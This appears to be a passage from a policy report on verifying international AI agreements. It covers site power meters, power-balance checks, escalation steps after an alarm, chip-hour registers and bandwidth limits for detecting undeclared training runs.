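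The chip counters reveal less, because they give no direct access to the model, its training data or its code. A site meter that takes ten readings a second measures the combined power of thousands of chips, so it is unlikely to reveal anything about individual users. It can still show when a developer starts a large run, how long the iterations last and how often the job crashes, all of which competitors would find useful.

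The verifier can limit the risk by collecting no more than the test requires. The site-level method reduces five minutes of readings to a single score, so a sealed device at the site could calculate the score, send only that, and delete the readings after a set period unless there is an alarm. The operator would want to inspect the device's software first, and the verifier would want to be sure nobody changes it afterwards.

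Secrecy also hinders research. Ko and Zhu could not check their training model against measurements from whole sites because operators treat those measurements as proprietary. Operators could give a trusted laboratory some older power recordings, labelled by type of work, with model names removed. Researchers could then measure false alarms at real inference sites before a regulator relies on the method.

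### Who controls the meter

The site-level method assumes that the verifier owns the meter, installs it and chooses its specification, and that the meter is tamper-evident, meaning that any interference leaves traces. Ansari considers this a more realistic standard than tamper-proof equipment, and compares it with the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Probes on individual chips would need closer supervision. Gargiulo and Kulp think the authority would probably have to monitor them continuously on site.

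A sealed meter is of little use if some of the power bypasses it. The verifier should list every supply to the computing halls, including on-site generators and batteries, and compare the totals. If the rack meters show an average of 75 MW and the site has a PUE of 1.20, the whole site should draw about 90 MW. If the utility and the on-site generators together supply 100 MW, the operator has to explain the other 10 MW. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests similar checks against the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output.

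A grid company's recorder could serve as a second source of power data, since neither the operator nor the verifier controls it. It can't replace the verifier's own meter if the site smooths its load, and the verifier would need legal authority to get the data.

### From an alarm to a finding

An alarm does not prove that an operator has broken the rules. At a site meter, it means the power draw has a rhythm like that of training. In a check against declared work, it means only that the chip did something that wasn't in the declaration. Kimpson compares this to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but isn't a violation. The operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to change its plans.

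An inquiry could proceed in this order, from the least intrusive step to the most:

1. Check the meter, and compare the rhythm with a list of known periodic loads at the site.
2. Keep recording for several days to see whether the rhythm continues.
3. Ask the operator which jobs were running, and compare their start and stop times with the power readings.
4. Inspect the site to see which chips were in use and how they are connected.
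5. Re-run a sample of the declared work and compare the results with the operator's records.

The last step requires computers that both sides trust, because the declared work may include secret models. Scher and Thiergart describe this as difficult to arrange, but the step would add a lot to what can be learned from the power readings. According to Kimpson and colleagues, re-running declared work can, under the most favourable conditions, lower the upper bound on hidden computation from more than the machine's full capacity to about 6% of it.

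Scher and Thiergart also propose that operators keep a register of what their chips do, so that a verifier can check whether the unaccounted chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. Meta's 83,000 GB200s provide about 179 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 million of them, or 16%, so the operator would have to account for more than 84% of its chip-hours to rule out such a run. Power readings can support the register by showing when the chips were idle.

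Scher and Thiergart think that classifying workloads from measures such as power is probably difficult when the operator is a well-resourced state, though temporary access to the operator's code would help. One alternative they favour is limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. For example, chips in a group of 128 could have fast links to each other, but links to the outside that are only fast enough to send text to users and too slow to exchange gradients for a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers can add evidence that instruments can't, such as why a job was running and who ordered it.
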